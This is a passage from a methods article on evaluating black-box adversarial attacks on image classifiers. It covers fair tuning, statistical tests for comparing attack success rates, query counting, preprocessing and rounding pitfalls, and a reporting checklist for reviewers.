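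A fairer rule is to give every attack the same number of tuning trials, on images that aren't in the final test. If no attack should know the preprocessing, the tuning also has to use a different service. Trying five settings on 100 images, with 1,000 queries per image for each setting, takes 500,000 queries per attack, or about 1.4 hours on a local model that answers 100 queries per second.

The final test should use new images because the best of five settings may have scored highest by chance. On 100 images, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points. If five settings were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest measured rate would exceed the true rate by about 6 points on average. The paper should report results for both the original and the tuned settings, with the number of trials.

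### How large a difference is convincing?

The standard error of a success rate p measured on n images is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With 1,000 images, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points for a rate near 50% and 0.7 points for a rate near 95%. *BlackboxBench* gives a formula that also covers query counts. If a test uses one image from each of C classes and each image's result lies between 0 and N, the standard error is at most √(N²/(4C)). With 1,000 classes and a budget of 10,000 queries, the standard error of the average query count could be as high as 158 queries. In practice, results varied little across five random sets of 1,000 images, and the attacks ranked in a consistent order.

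Two attacks tested on separate sets of 1,000 images, with rates near 50%, need a difference of about 4.4 points to pass the usual 95% test. Running both on the same images usually gives a more sensitive comparison, because some images resist every attack and others fall to almost any. Let b be the number of images that only attack A fools, and c the number that only attack B fools. The difference is convincing if

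|b − c| / √(b + c)

is above about 2. Suppose A fools 520 of 1,000 images and B fools 490. If A alone fools 40 and B alone fools 10, the result is 4.2, which is strong evidence for A. If A alone fools 240 and B alone fools 210, it is only 1.4. The success rates are the same in both cases, so readers need the results for each image.

When b + c is small, an exact calculation is better. In Krone and colleagues' test on Inception v3, Square Attack missed 4 of 1,000 images and RIBA missed 8. The evidence for Square Attack is strongest if RIBA missed the same 4, leaving 4 images that only Square Attack fooled. Even then, two equally good attacks would produce a 4–0 split in either direction one time in eight.

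A similar calculation shows whether two attacks, A and B, gain unequally from an advantage. For each image, the tester scores a success as 1 and a failure as 0, works out each attack's gain and subtracts B's gain from A's. The average of these differences over all n images is the overall difference in gains, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n. With a standard deviation of 0.7 and 1,000 images, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points.

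Random choices within an attack also add some variation. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, with four random seeds on each of four networks. The standard deviation of the remaining accuracy was at most 0.018 points. A single random-search attack could vary more, so each attack needs its own repeated runs. The tester should average the runs on each image rather than count them as separate images.

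### Counting failures and choosing a limit

*BlackboxBench* averages query counts over successful attacks only. To measure how hard a network is to attack, it divides this average by the success rate, which still undercounts the queries used in failed attacks. For example, an attack that succeeds on half the images, with an average of 1,000 queries, scores 2,000. If it uses a full budget of 10,000 queries on each of the other images, it actually uses 11,000 queries per success. Testers can avoid this problem by publishing the number of queries at the first success for each image and marking the failures. Readers can then work out the success rate at any smaller budget.

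A single perturbation limit can also favour one attack, especially among attacks that look for the smallest change. Cinà and colleagues instead plot the network's accuracy against the limit and measure the area A under the curve. An attack's score is

(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*),

where ρ is the accuracy without an attack. A* is the area under the curve for the best result that any attack in the benchmark achieved on each image, and ε₀ is the limit at which that curve reaches zero. An attack that always matches the best result scores 100%. Adding a stronger attack to the benchmark can lower the other scores, so scores from different sets of attacks aren't comparable.

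### What do benchmarks and libraries enforce?

*BlackboxBench* covers 29 query-based and 30 transfer attacks. It gives them images that have already been preprocessed, so the changes made by its query-based attacks don't have to survive resizing. The general pseudocode for decision-based attacks doesn't clip or round, though the code for individual attacks may clip. The README's example settings file, which is for a transfer attack, has entries for the norm, limit, step size and random seed, but not for the original image size or rounding. Its limit of 0.03 equals 7.65 grey levels, so an attack that changes a stored pixel value by the full limit produces a fractional value, which an ordinary image file can't store.

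*BlackboxBench* tests image sizes from 32 to 400 pixels and reports that attacks succeed less often on smaller images. The test replaces each network's official preprocessing with a resize to the chosen size. The attack then changes the resized image, so the test doesn't measure the advantage of skipping the resizer. Its result therefore may not contradict Wu and colleagues, who found that Square Attack and Bandits did worse on larger images.

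RobustBench, Croce and colleagues' ranking of networks by their resistance to attack, excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, such as those that round their inputs. That makes sense for a benchmark built mainly on gradient-based attacks, but it rules out a service that saves every image as an 8-bit file. Black-box attacks don't need the network's gradient, so a comparison between them needn't exclude classifiers that round their inputs.

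An attack's name doesn't fully specify the code and settings a tester ran. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and the inventors' code. One version of APGD, a gradient-based attack, scored 90.9% in the inventors' code and about 26% in the ART library's implementation, which used five random starts instead of one and ran out of queries sooner. But the original code isn't always the strongest. In an L-infinity test on ImageNet, the inventors' APGD scored 39.1%, while the AdvLib library's implementation, which has a different default loss function, scored 97%.

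Cinà and colleagues' findings are about white-box attacks, but black-box attacks also depend on such defaults. To check how any library handles pixel values, a tester can give it a target that records each array's shape, minimum and maximum, and whether its values fall on the 256 levels.

### A reporting table

The table below applies one reporting template to Square Attack, as Wu and colleagues tested it on a local model and on DeepAPI.

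| What to report | Local model | DeepAPI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the test | Attack on the network alone | Attack on an upload service |
| Feedback | Scores | Scores; number of classes not stated |
| Knowledge of preprocessing | Input size, in effect | None described |
| What the attack changes | Resized array | Photograph at its original size |
| Permitted values | Decimals; Square Attack clips them itself | Whole numbers from 0 to 255 |
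| File format | None | Not stated for this test |
| Network | Not named | Not named; the service offers three |
| Images | 1,000, one per class | 1,000, one per class |
| Perturbation limit | L-infinity, 0.05 | L-infinity, 0.05 |
| Check of the saved file | None described | None described |
| Query budget per image | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Queries to identify preprocessing | Not needed | None described |
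| Tuning | None described | None described |
| Success rate and average queries | Charts only | Charts only |
| Results for each image | Not in the paper | Not in the paper |

The gaps matter most where the two columns should match. Without the network's name, for instance, a reader can't confirm that both tests attacked the same network. A complete table would also give the versions of the attack code and image library, and a list of the images. Croce and colleagues publish such a list for RobustBench.

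### Signs of a hidden advantage

A reviewer can often spot a possible advantage from the paper alone:

- The paper describes a threat to real services, but the only picture size it mentions is the network's. Duwe (2026), in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks*, warns that companies may cut off users who send too many queries, then gives 3 × 224 × 224 as an example of the "original image size".
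- The limit isn't a whole number of grey levels, and the paper doesn't mention rounding.
- The new attack has a setting matched to the network's input size, while the older attacks keep their defaults.
- The baseline figures come from another paper, which may have used different preprocessing.
- The query average leaves out failures, or the queries used for tuning and for identifying the preprocessing.

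Reading the code can answer some of these questions. If the program resizes each photograph while loading it and passes the result to the attack, the attack works at the model input. If the program never converts the images to 8-bit values, the published success rate may include images that nobody could upload. The reviewer can ask the researchers to save the finished images as PNG files, reload them and report how many still fool the network. Measuring the advantage of working at the model's input size requires running the attack again on the full-size photographs.
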